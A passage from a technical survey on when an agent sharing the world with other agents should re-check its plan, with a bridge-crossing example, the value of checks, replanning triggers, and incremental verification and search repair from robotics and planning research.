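On the bridge, such an equilibrium includes some bluffing. Suppose the headlights come on at minute three, when backing out means a loss of 3, and ignore anything the lorry driver might learn later. Going on and backing out are then equally good when the risk is about 0.12. Seeing headlights puts the risk at that level if waiting drivers show them with probability 0.35. The lorry driver must back out just often enough to make bluffing barely worthwhile. A bluffing rate of 0.6 couldn't last, because headlights would then imply a risk of only 0.07. The lorry driver would do better to keep going, and the bluffers would gain nothing.

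Two strangers at a bridge are unlikely to do this calculation, which assumes that each knows what the other stands to lose and how the other usually behaves. It is more useful as a warning about likelihoods that the agent learned from past behaviour. Once an agent reliably withdraws in response to some signal, others have a reason to send it, and those likelihoods are no longer accurate.

### Moves that nobody expected

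Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of what the agent observed. If an action has zero probability in equilibrium, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and the definition of equilibrium then allows almost any belief. These beliefs matter even if nobody takes the action, because what people expect others to conclude from it can deter them from taking it.

Wolitzky gives the example of a firm of high, medium or low quality that decides whether to hire a worker. The worker can't see the firm's quality and wants to work hard only for a good firm. In one equilibrium, no firm hires because each expects the worker to treat an offer as proof of low quality and do as little as possible. Since no firm makes an offer, nothing contradicts the worker's belief.

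Theorists have proposed extra rules to exclude beliefs like this. The best known is the Intuitive Criterion of Cho and Kreps, under which the receiver rules out any kind of sender that could not gain from the action under any reasonable response. It would not help here, because even a low-quality firm would gain if the worker worked hard. A stricter rule does exclude this equilibrium, but theorists do not agree on how strict the rules should be. Wolitzky also describes a simpler solution, which is to assume that the receiver sees every action with some error. No observation then has zero probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. An agent in the middle of an action can do something similar by never assigning zero probability to anything it might see.

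### Preparations as signals

Much of what an agent sees during an action is preparation that others can still change. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) models players who start with a prepared action, can watch each other, and get chances to revise at random moments until a deadline. *Information Transmission in Revision Games* (Guéron, 2019) adds a player who knows something the other doesn't.

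When both players want the same outcome, the informed player reveals the facts by preparing the action that suits those facts. Near the deadline, the informed player instead tries to coordinate with the other player, probably because the other may get no further chance to react and a mismatch could become final. The same preparation can therefore be weaker evidence about the facts late in the game than early on, and an agent that uses one likelihood ratio throughout would read too much into the late moves.

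When an informed and an uninformed player have conflicting interests, what the informed player reveals depends on who gets more chances to revise. If the informed player gets fewer, the result is similar to the case of shared interests. If the uninformed player gets fewer, the informed player may conceal everything when the two start out coordinated, but must reveal something when they start out mismatched. An unchanged preparation is therefore weak evidence when the other side is already satisfied with the situation.

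### When no hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the hypotheses the agent has listed. Suppose the vehicle opposite creeps sideways with its hazard lights flashing. The lorry driver thinks that a driver about to enter would do this with probability 0.001 and one who means to wait with probability 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.34. But the observation was very unlikely under both hypotheses, so another explanation, such as a breakdown, is more likely. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) points out that updated beliefs rank the hypotheses against each other without showing that any of them is correct.

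One remedy is to widen the set of possibilities in advance. Suppose the lorry driver had moved 0.01 of probability from waiting to "something else", and that odd behaviour of this kind has a probability of 0.05 under "something else". After the sideways creep, the probabilities would be 0.78 for "something else", 0.15 for waiting and 0.08 for entering. The lorry driver would then know that the usual reading of the other vehicle had failed, and would not treat 0.34 as a sound estimate.

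*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small flying robot that shares a room with a walking person and adjusts by degrees how far it relies on its predictions of that person's movements. The robot predicts that the person will head for a known destination, and a number β sets how far it relies on this prediction. The probability of each possible step is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how well the step serves the supposed goal. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and at high β the person is predicted to take the best step almost always. The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them after each observed step, giving older steps less weight. When the person does something unexpected, low values of β become more probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the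 robot keeps further away without having to work out what the person is actually doing.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated robot. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while robots with a fixed high or low β came closer. The adaptive robot also arrived sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from its list, it was several seconds faster than the other two and about as safe. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the robot. The method also assumes that people don't react, which is a serious gap when the other agent is watching the robot too.

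Albrecht and Ramamoorthy propose a direct test for whether to reject a model of another agent. At each step, the agent simulates what the other would have done if the model were right. It then scores the real and simulated sequences and rejects the model if the real one would be very unusual under that model. In simulations with agents that ignored each other's moves, the test was often close to 100 percent accurate and took a few thousandths of a second per step. With agents that responded to each other, it failed to reject many wrong models, because an agent sees only the behaviour that its own actions bring out. It did better when the agent acted at random, which provoked a wider range of responses. A lorry driver halfway across a bridge can't experiment like this and has only a handful of observations, compared with 10,000 steps in the simulations.

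An agent that has rejected its model can build a new one or, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest, switch to a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. After the sideways creep, the lorry driver has no idea how likely "something else" is to end with a vehicle on the bridge. The risk could be anywhere from 0.08, if it never does, to 0.85, if it always does. The worst result of going on is a loss of 100, compared with a loss of 3 for backing out at minute three, so maximin means backing out. The same rule would have kept the lorry off the bridge entirely, since a meeting was possible from the start, so it makes sense as a last resort when the ordinary hypotheses have failed. Even then, the agent has to assume some limit on what others can do, as Pek and Althoff's car does in assuming that other drivers will obey the traffic rules.

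## Which observations should set off a re-check

A re-check takes time and attention, so an agent can't run one after everything it sees. The bridge shows how to work out what a single look is worth. Suppose that at minute three the lorry driver can look across to see whether the driver opposite has switched on the headlights. On the earlier figures, drivers about to enter do this with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.15, so the chance of seeing headlights is

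0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1875.

If the lights are on, the risk is 0.24. Going on would then bring 10 − 110 × 0.24 = −16.4 on average, so the lorry driver should back out and lose only 3. If the lights are off, the risk is about 0.006 and going on brings 9.32. A driver who looks can therefore expect

0.8125 × 9.32 − 0.1875 × 3 = 7.01.

A driver who doesn't look will go on regardless, with an expected value of 4.5. Looking raises the expected value by 2.51, to 7.01, so the driver should look if doing so loses less than that gain. At minute eight, backing out loses 8 instead of 3, so the same look raises the expected value only to 6.08, a gain of 1.58.

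The look helps only when the lights are on, because only then does it change what the driver does. The driver then loses t, the minute of withdrawal, instead of an average of 16.4. The value of the look is 0.1875 × (16.4 − t), which falls by about 0.19 for every minute of delay. In general, the value of a check is the probability that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

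A check that can't change the decision is useless, even if it changes the agent's beliefs. If waiting drivers bluff so often that seeing headlights raises the estimated risk only to 0.07, going on is still better than backing out. The lorry driver would go on whether the lights were on or off, so there is no reason to look.

A later look can be worth more than an earlier one, because the evidence may improve. If the driver opposite will have clearly decided by minute eight, looking then lets the lorry driver go on in 95 percent of cases and back out in 5 percent. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.1, so the late look is worth 4.6, nearly twice as much as the look for headlights at minute three.

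### What a check gains and costs

Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, applies the same reasoning to plans with several steps. In the simplest example, a traveller goes from A to C by way of B, and the road from B to C may become impassable. Checking the road just before leaving B is worth

Pr(road blocked) × (value of the best detour from B − value of running into the blockage).

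If the traveller already plans to check at B, checking at A as well helps only to the extent that a detour from A is better than a detour from B. If the two detours are about equally good, the traveller can wait until B. An early check may even mislead the traveller, since a traffic jam several hours ahead may clear before they reach it.

One of Boutilier's test problems shows how easily an agent can check too much. A three-step plan is worth 20 if it succeeds. If the last step can't work, an agent that finds out just before trying it gets 4 from the best alternative, and an agent that tries it anyway gets 2. Each condition has a 1 percent chance of failing at each stage. If the last condition held at the start, the probability that it has failed by step three is about 0.02, so even a perfectly reliable report at that point adds only 0.02 × (4 − 2) = 0.04 in expected value, while requesting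 it subtracts 0.7.

Finding the best schedule of checks takes a lot of computation. For this small problem, the exact solution took 2.7 hours on a computer of the time. Boutilier also tried treating each condition as if it were the only one that could fail, which took less than six seconds and lost about 5 percent of the value on average. When every condition was at least 90 percent likely to hold, this shortcut made no mistakes. However, the method assumes that conditions fail independently, and a single decision by another agent can break several at once.

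For agents built on language models, the main drawback of a re-check is often delay. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such agents took to replan in simulated environments. In one navigation task with a deadline of 2.5 seconds per plan, 85.5 percent of the plans arrived late because the text the model had to read grew with the agent's history and with messages from other agents. The agent still completed every task, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Cutting the less useful text reduced late plans to 4.7 percent. In a harder task, the agent failed without such cuts and succeeded 80 percent of the time with them.

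Delay matters more when the loss from withdrawing grows every minute. If looking across the bridge takes two minutes, a driver who starts at minute three can't back out until minute five, and the value of looking falls from 2.51 to 2.14.

Liu and colleagues also limit how often the agent replans. After each new plan, a "cooldown" stops it from replanning for a set number of steps, and a "commit" window makes it follow a changed plan for a minimum time. Repeated failures can override both. An agent acting among others needs another exception just before the point of no return, where a cooldown that began with a harmless surprise should not block a re-check.

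### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared simple policies for reconsidering a plan in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points for filling them. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and a third kind after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

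A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose between them in advance. Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose while running. They built on work by Russell and Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action, worth taking if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the time it takes. In Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach a hole to score, they reduced this to a simple rule. The agent continues as long as

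distance to the current hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes.

Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and about two holes have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. The threshold for reconsidering is then 5 steps, so an agent four steps from its hole carries on and one eight steps away reconsiders.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored higher than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. The cautious agent began to outscore the bold one at a rate of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, and the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

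Oddly, the adaptive agent reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. But their Tileworld rule leaves out what the agent loses by deliberating, which their general theory subtracts, so the agent may have reconsidered too often. The researchers also told the agent how often holes appear, an advantage strangers rarely have.

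Cariani discusses a later version of this model by Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons and doubts that its two quantities are good estimates of what deliberation is worth. They ignore how many points each hole carries, for example, and a rule this specific won't carry over to other tasks. Cariani's own proposal is to compare the current plan with a rival on one feature at a time, using only features that the agent can assess at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one such feature i,

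dᵢ(rival) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ measures how good an option is in that respect and τᵢ is a threshold for that feature. In Tileworld, a new hole worth far more points would be enough, and so would one much closer to the agent. The agent doesn't combine points and distance into an overall judgement at this stage, because that is the work of deliberation.

The rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, such as when a valuable hole is too far away to be worth the trip. Cariani accepts this, since a trigger that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. In risk assessment, missed changes are more serious than false alarms. Several features may each get slightly worse without reaching their thresholds, yet together make the plan too dangerous. An agent can also seldom assess another agent's intentions without effort. The lorry driver can apply the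 rule to headlights or movement on the far bank, but has to choose the thresholds with the other driver's likely intentions in mind. Cariani leaves the comparison of the rule with its rivals to later simulations.

### Four kinds of trigger

An agent that acts among others can use four kinds of trigger, which need different information and fail in different ways.

| Trigger | What the agent needs | What it can miss |
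|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A clock | Changes that do their harm between two checks |
| Changed premise | A list of premises and a way to observe them | Changes in facts that nobody listed |
| Surprise at another agent's behaviour | A prediction of what that agent will do | Changes that look normal at first, and any change while the agent has no firm prediction |
| Nearness to the point of no return | An estimate of when that point comes | Early signs, when withdrawing would have cost less |

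Cariani criticises checking at fixed intervals because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. This is right when the agent can see the relevant changes. When it can't, the passing of time is a reason to check, because the longer the lorry driver goes without looking at the far bank, the more likely something has happened there. The drawback of fixed intervals is that an agent that checks every four minutes will discover a change two minutes late on average.

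Re-checking only when a premise changes is more selective, and an annotated plan already lists the facts that still matter. But some premises become false too late for a re-check to help. "The far half of the bridge is empty" becomes false only when the other vehicle is already on it. Surprise can trigger a re-check earlier, when a driver whom the lorry driver expected to wait starts to roll forward.

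Nearing the point of no return should trigger a re-check so that the agent decides whether to go on while it can still withdraw. Unlike the other triggers, this one gives the agent no new information about the world. It works best when withdrawing becomes much harder at a known step, as when a software agent is about to send an email or settle a payment. Boutilier calls such steps "critical points" and suggests monitoring only those when a plan is too long to monitor throughout. The agent has to start the check early enough to finish it and still withdraw. On the bridge, where withdrawing gets steadily harder, a driver who relied on this trigger alone would often withdraw later than necessary.

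Each trigger can catch changes that the others miss, so an agent can combine them. It can re-check when a premise changes or something surprises it, always before a step it can't undo, and at fixed intervals for anything it can't observe or didn't think to list.

### Surprise at a teammate's behaviour

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) tested surprise as a trigger for a re-check. Its program, BayesBeliefAgent, plays a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and make burritos. A language model picks the agent's next job, such as fetching rice or washing a plate, and a simpler program carries it out. The agent can see its teammate's movements but has to infer which job the teammate is doing. The teammates were 12 trained programs with different preferences, such as washing and plating or chopping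 and boiling.

The agent applies Bayes' rule to every job the teammate might be doing. The probability of job ψ after the teammate's actions a₁ to aₙ is

b(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) × π(a₁ | ψ) × … × π(aₙ | ψ),

rescaled so that the probabilities of all the jobs add up to one. The starting probability b₀ depends on how often the teammate seems to have done each job so far, with one added to every count so that no job starts at zero. The term π(a | ψ) is the probability that someone doing job ψ would take action a. The agent doesn't know how its teammate works, so it uses its own way of doing the job as a model. It looks back at most ten steps.

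To check for a surprise, the agent calculates how probable the teammate's recent actions would be if the teammate were doing the job the agent currently thinks most likely. A result below 0.04 counts as a contradiction. The agent runs this check before updating its beliefs, because the update can hide the contradiction. Suppose the agent gives washing a probability of 0.8 and chopping 0.2, and the teammate then walks to the chopping board. That walk has a probability of 0.02 if the teammate is washing and 0.7 if the teammate is chopping. Under the old belief, the result is 0.02, which is a contradiction. After the update, chopping has a probability of 0.9 and explains the walk, so an agent that tested only then would find nothing surprising.

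One odd movement may mean nothing, so the agent interrupts its own job only if four further conditions hold:

- Its best guess about the teammate has stayed the same for three updates.
- It gave that guess a probability of at least 0.65.
- It is in the middle of a job.
- At least six steps have passed since the last interruption of this kind.

The language model then chooses a new job, using the updated beliefs. The first two conditions prevent a re-check if the agent has never formed a clear idea of its teammate, so an erratic teammate may never set one off. The contradiction test multiplies up to ten probabilities, so ten actions that were each 70 percent likely would count as a contradiction, since 0.7¹⁰ is 0.028, which is below the threshold of 0.04. That threshold makes sense only if the agent can predict each action almost with certainty. A statistical test with a guaranteed limit on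 false alarms would avoid this problem.

Goel and colleagues compared their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, with ProAgent, an existing program that chooses a new job only when the current one ends, becomes impossible or takes too long. The two identified the teammate's job about equally well, with 79 and 78 percent accuracy in the most open kitchen. But in 41 percent of the decisions where ProAgent had identified the job correctly, it still chose or continued a job that was outdated, duplicated the teammate's or didn't fit with it. The researchers call this the belief-action gap, and for BayesBeliefAgent it was 20 percent. After a contradiction, BayesBeliefAgent switched to a suitable job within three steps 66 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for ProAgent.

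Adding beliefs about the teammate to the language model's instructions gave only part of this benefit. With teammates who preferred washing and plating in the open kitchen, an agent with neither the beliefs nor the interruptions scored 1,080 on average. Adding only the beliefs raised this to 1,190, adding only the interruptions raised it to 1,405, and adding both raised it to 1,533. Using a newer language model didn't help ProAgent, which scored 732 with GPT-4o and 629 with GPT-5.2.

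The researchers then kept the beliefs in the instructions and changed only the trigger. These are the results for the same kitchen and teammates:

| Trigger | Average reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (BayesBeliefAgent) | 1,533 | 2.0 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| Teammate finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| A second language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |

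The rewards are too close to rank, because BayesBeliefAgent's score had a standard deviation of 410. The difference in replans is large, but it overstates the saving. An episode lasts 2,400 steps and a job times out after about 30, so every version has to choose a job at least about 80 times. The replan counts must therefore include only interruptions, not these routine choices.

Re-checking after a surprise helped much less in some settings. In a kitchen where neither player can finish a dish alone, BayesBeliefAgent scored between 9 and 18, ProAgent between 0 and 9, and the belief-action gap fell only from 47 to 42 percent. The researchers attribute this to the language model's weak planning, which a better trigger can't fix. In the open kitchen, with teammates who preferred cooking, replanning every ten steps scored 515 and the contradiction trigger only 337. Agents trained specifically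 for the game, without a language model, also beat BayesBeliefAgent in most settings. The study didn't include human teammates, who may change their minds less predictably.

### When frequent replanning helps

The cooking study also lacks a comparison with two interruptions at random moments, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from good timing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, using a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target within 35 steps. The robot uses a learned model to predict how the block will move. It succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 29.4 when it replanned every two steps, 16.8 every four and 12.9 every six.

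Much of the benefit of replanning at every step came from the extra searching that each new plan involves, so the result is weaker evidence for constant re-checking than it appears. When the robot replanned every four steps and searched four times as long for each plan, it succeeded on 34.2 tasks, about the same as when it replanned at every step. Frequent replanning also helped when the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which left few or no prediction errors to correct.

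They then tried four triggers, including one that fired when the block or pusher had strayed from its predicted position. At one setting, this trigger succeeded on 27.1 tasks, compared with 22.2 for replanning equally often at random times. The researchers then ran each task with the trigger's schedule from a different task, and these borrowed schedules also succeeded on 27.1. The trigger therefore probably beat random timing because it replanned more often in the first ten steps, when most tasks are won, rather than because it responded to what was happening. None of the four triggers clearly beat its borrowed schedules in the number of tasks completed. However, the tasks were all short and similar, and a borrowed schedule would probably fit less well where other agents can change course at any time.

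Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, found almost the opposite of the basic pushing result for a fleet of robots. In their simulations, 5 to 25 robots crossed a shared floor, and an obstacle such as a person temporarily blocked one of them. A control program already prevented collisions by making the robots wait for one another in the planned order, so the only possible benefit of a new plan was to save time. Replanning at a random moment brought almost no benefit on average, and it helped in only about 7 percent of the 12,000 experiments.

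The researchers trained a neural network to predict how much time a new plan would save. The best predictors were the delays so far and, to a lesser extent, how much longer the robots would wait for each other as a result. The size of the map and the number of robots hardly mattered. In 3,600 test runs, the network triggered replanning 301 times and recovered 94.6 percent of the time that replanning could have saved, and its worst false alarm lost two seconds.

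The 94.6 percent figure comes from runs in which the network decided only whether to replan at one randomly chosen moment, so it doesn't show how much the network could have saved by choosing the moment itself. The available savings came to 5,047 seconds over 3,600 runs, an average of 1.4 seconds per run, while the robots in a run travelled for about 368 seconds in total. The network is useful because it finds the few runs in which a new plan saves a lot, sometimes nearly 200 seconds.

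The studies reach different conclusions about how often to replan, mainly because settings differ in how often a new plan changes the decision and how much time or computation it takes. The pushing robot's situation changes with every push, each search finds a better plan, and planning takes 19 of the 100 milliseconds available, so there is little reason not to replan at every step. In the cooking game, an interruption helps mainly when the teammate switches jobs, and each interruption requires a call to a language model. In the robot fleet, the existing plan is usually still the best available, even after a delay.

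None of these studies measured harm. A missed re-check meant lost points or seconds, and the fleet's control program prevented collisions whether or not anyone replanned. When a missed re-check could lead to a serious accident, the agent should respond to much weaker signs. A check that changes the decision only once in a thousand times still saves an average of 1 per check if that change prevents a loss of 1,000.

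## Reusing earlier computation in a re-check

An agent can re-check more often if each re-check takes less work. By the time it re-checks, the agent has usually planned a route, estimated a risk or verified a manoeuvre. If it kept the intermediate results, it may need to redo only the part that another agent's choice has affected. But it also risks keeping a result that is no longer true.

### Solving a formula in advance

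The lorry driver works out the formula 10 − 110p once and then only has to put in each new value of p. Computer scientists do the same for larger systems. In model checking, a program works through every state a system can reach to find out whether something bad can happen, or how probable it is. In parametric model checking, the program leaves the uncertain probabilities as variables, so the result is a formula instead of a number.

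Suppose an agent is trying to get through a gate. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, another agent fatally blocks it with probability p, and otherwise the agent tries again. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state. Let F be the probability that the agent eventually fails. It either fails on this attempt or goes back to where it started, so

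F = p + (1 − s − p) × F, which gives F = p / (p + s).

With s = 0.6 and p = 0.05, the probability of failure is 0.077. If the agent then learns that the other agent is more aggressive and raises p to 0.2, the probability of failure becomes 0.25. The update takes one division and no new analysis. The formula still holds after any number of unsuccessful attempts because each repeat returns the agent to the same state. The agent can also use the formula to decide when to re-check. If it accepts a failure probability of at most 0.1, it should re-check when p rises above s/9, or about 0.067.

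The formula is exact for any values of s and p, but only while the chain keeps the same states and the same possible moves. Suppose the other agent gains a new move and can now damage the agent's vehicle, which happens on each attempt with probability 0.1. After that, an attempt succeeds with probability only 0.3 and meets a fatal block with probability 0.2, so a damaged vehicle eventually fails with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The overall probability of failure is now

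(0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.05 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.12.

The old formula still gives 0.077 because it doesn't include the new move, and nothing in the result shows the error. The formula also fails if the other agent learns from each attempt and blocks the next one more often, because p is then no longer constant, as the formula requires.

Sometimes an action that looks new is an old one under another name. Bernabei and Pugliese (2026), in *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets*, give the example of a program that monitors whether a system encrypts each message before sending it. The program looks for an action called Encryptor, so it no longer recognises the encryption when an update makes the system use CryptoEngine instead. Bernabei and Pugliese compare the actions immediately before and after each of the two. If CryptoEngine appears between the same actions as Encryptor did,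 it probably has the same role.

They present such matches as candidates, not as proof. Two systems can match perfectly in this respect even if one repeats a step five times and the other three. A component that only compresses messages could also occupy the same position as one that encrypts them. To keep its old formula, an agent therefore needs separate evidence that the unfamiliar move has the same effects as the familiar one.

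### Recomputing only what changed

When a result combines many parts, the agent can store a value for each part. *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2018) does this for computer programs. It represents a program as a tree in which the value at each node depends only on the nodes below it. After a change, the method recomputes the changed part and then the values on the path from there to the top. If a value on that path is unchanged, the method stops, because nothing above it can have changed. In one application, the value at the top is the probability that a program made of unreliable functions completes its task.

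In a made-up example of a delivery, loading succeeds with probability 0.95 and unloading with probability 0.98. Between the two, the agent crosses a river by bridge (0.9) or ferry (0.8), whichever is more reliable. The delivery therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.84. If the ferry's figure falls to 0.6, the best crossing is still 0.9, so the agent doesn't need to recalculate the overall figure. If instead someone starts roadworks and the bridge's figure falls to 0.7 while the ferry's is still 0.8, the best crossing becomes 0.8. The agent then recalculates only the overall figure, which is 0.74.

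Reusing earlier results gives the same answer as a full recalculation, but both are wrong if the tree leaves out a connection between its parts. For example, if one strike could stop both the loading crew and the ferry, the agent can't simply multiply their probabilities.

The amount of work saved depends on where the change falls. Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties*, apply the approach to programs in a large subset of C. The approach was faster than verifying the whole program again when programmers had annotated every part with what must be true before and after it. Without full annotations, the time saved varied widely with the program's structure and the position of the change. If a changed part still does what its annotation requires, nothing outside it needs another check. The conditions recorded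 for each step of a plan can limit an agent's re-check in the same way.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Verse*, reuse results for scenes with several agents, such as cars that change lanes to avoid each other. Their software, Verse, works out all the positions the agents could reach, one short time step after another. At each step, it checks whether any agent could make a decision, such as changing lanes, and calculates where the agents could be at the end of the step. It stores both kinds of result and applies a different rule to each:

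- It reuses a decision check only if the possible positions and the decision rule are exactly the same as before.
- It reuses a movement calculation if the new set of possible positions lies inside the stored one and the agents are doing the same things, such as keeping to their lanes.

Suppose Verse has already calculated where a car could go if it starts between 0 and 10 metres along the road. It can reuse that result for a car that starts between 2 and 8 metres. The result will include every position this car can reach, along with some it can't. Reuse may therefore cause a false alarm, but it won't make Verse miss a collision. However, the stored results may already contain errors, because Verse usually estimates them statistically from simulated movements.

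Li and colleagues timed the method on a scene with eight cars, three of which avoided the others while five drove straight ahead at constant speed:

| Change since the last verification | From scratch | With stored results | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 451 s | 55 s | 88% |
| One car starts 10.5 metres further on | 366 s | 350 s | 4% |
| One car changes lanes 4.5 metres behind another instead of 5 | 422 s | 230 s | 45% |

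Reuse probably helped more with the changed decision rule than with the changed starting position because the car behaves exactly as before until the rule applies, while a car that starts elsewhere is in a different place from the beginning. Verse found a stored result for about 73 percent of its lookups in both cases, so the missing results must have been much slower to compute in one case than in the other. The share of results an agent can reuse is therefore a poor predictor of how much time it will save.

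The range of starting positions was also very narrow. Three cars could start up to 5 centimetres to either side of a set point, and the other five had no leeway, so a car that started anywhere else was bound to fall outside the stored sets. An agent that expects to re-check could verify a wider range beforehand, which would make later situations more likely to fall inside it but would also cause more false alarms. Even the fastest verification in the table took almost a minute. Li and colleagues built Verse for engineers who test variations of a design, and a moving agent would need something much faster.

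### Repairing a search tree

An agent can use the plan annotations described earlier to detect that its plan may no longer be the best, but it then has to plan again from scratch. Fritz and McIlraith, in *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, avoid this by keeping the whole search. Their planner uses A*, a standard method that builds a tree of possible action sequences and keeps them in a list sorted by estimated total cost. This estimate is the cost so far plus a guess at the remaining cost, and the guess must never be too high. The planner always extends the first sequence in the list. When the first sequence reaches the goal, it is the best plan.

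As in their monitoring method, the planner stores formulas and recalculates only those that mention a changed fact. Here it has them for every action in the tree: whether the action is possible, what it costs and how much cost remains after it. After recalculating, it repairs the tree in three steps:

1. It removes every sequence that contains an action that has become impossible, and adds any action that has become possible.
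2. It corrects the estimated cost of each remaining sequence that the change affects.
3. It sorts the list again. If the first sequence reaches the goal, that is the new plan. Otherwise, the search continues from there.

Fritz and McIlraith prove that this produces the same plan as starting again. In the earlier shopping example, a price rise forced the buyer to replan because the unfinished entry for Market 3, at 45, had become the cheapest. With the search tree, the buyer only has to extend that entry. If crates at Market 3 cost 1 each, buying four brings the total to 49 before the drive back. This is already more than the 48 for Market 1, so the search ends.

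In tests on a shopping problem, repairing the tree was on average 34 times as fast as replanning when no further search was needed, and 11 times as fast when it was needed. The advantage was smaller on an air travel problem, where repair took an average of 0.14 seconds and replanning took 0.51.

Repair also helps when other agents keep acting during planning. Replanning from scratch usually takes about as long after a small change as after a large one, so the world may have changed again before the new plan is ready. A repair takes less time when less has changed. If planning takes 10 seconds, for example, repairing the plan to account for what changed in that time might take 8. Less changes in 8 seconds than in 10, so the next repair might take 6, and so on until the planner catches up.

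Fritz and McIlraith tested this by changing a random fact, by up to 40 percent, ten times in the period that undisturbed planning would take. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the planner caught up within 30 times that period:

| Problem | Repair only after planning ends | Repair after every change |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping 1 | 43 | 80 |
| Shopping 2 | 24 | 79 |
| Shopping 3 | 32 | 89 |
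| Air travel 1 | 6 | 93 |
| Air travel 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Air travel 3 | 0 | 25 |

Repairing the tree at once is clearly better than finishing a plan that is already out of date. But in two of the air travel problems, the planner usually failed to catch up even when it repaired the tree at once. An agent that relies on repair therefore needs a time limit, after which it takes its fallback.

In *Planning in The Face of Frequent Exogenous Events*, an earlier version of the work, Fritz and McIlraith assume that the time spent planning doesn't affect how good a plan is. They acknowledge that a worse plan found quickly may turn out better if it avoids a catastrophe. The assumption matters during an action. On the bridge, for example, it fails because the loss from backing out grows every minute.

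### Plans for every starting time

An agent can also plan before it knows when it will need the plan. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, describe a robot that is waiting for a restaurant to finish cooking a meal. It can deliver the meal by a fast road in 10 minutes or a slow one in 20, but a freight train will block the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. The best plan depends on when the meal is ready:

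| Meal ready | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes later |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | Take the slow road | 20 minutes later |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train to pass, then take the fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes later |

The robot stores the whole table and looks up its plan when the meal is ready. To build the table, the algorithm finds the best plan for the earliest departure, works out how long that plan stays the best, and repeats the search from the moment it stops being so. Thomas and colleagues prove that the table grows at most in proportion to the number of periods in which each place or move is safe. In the more general problem, where travel times can vary in any way, the number of plans can grow far faster.

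They also measured how often ordinary replanning would be too slow, using three maps with obstacles that appeared and disappeared. Planning took only milliseconds, but that was longer than the resulting plan stayed valid in 0.6 percent of cases on one map, 10.8 percent on another and 11.1 percent on the third. In those cases, an agent that relied on replanning would have finished with a plan that was already invalid, and might never have set off.

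The tables themselves take much longer to compute. On the same three maps, the algorithm computed a table for the next 100 seconds of departures in less than 100 seconds in only 34.5, 36.1 and 80.5 percent of cases. The lowest figure came from the map where replanning almost always worked. On the first two maps, an agent usually couldn't have kept its table up to date while moving and would have had to compute it beforehand.

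A more serious limit is that the algorithm needs the future movements of every obstacle as input. The table handles uncertainty about the agent's own timing but not about other agents' decisions, and it may become wrong as soon as one of them changes course. It works better when agents announce their plans. Thomas and colleagues describe a railway application in which each train has a table based on the other trains' announced plans. A delayed train looks up its new route and announces it, and the others update their tables. Thomas and colleagues also suggest that a self-driving car could keep a table of emergency manoeuvres, with one for every moment at which the car in front might brake hard.

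### Re-solving part of a game with hidden information

A chess player can work forwards from the current position and ignore how it arose. This approach fails when players have private information, because a player's reasons for entering a situation depend on what else that player could have done. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this with a simple game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

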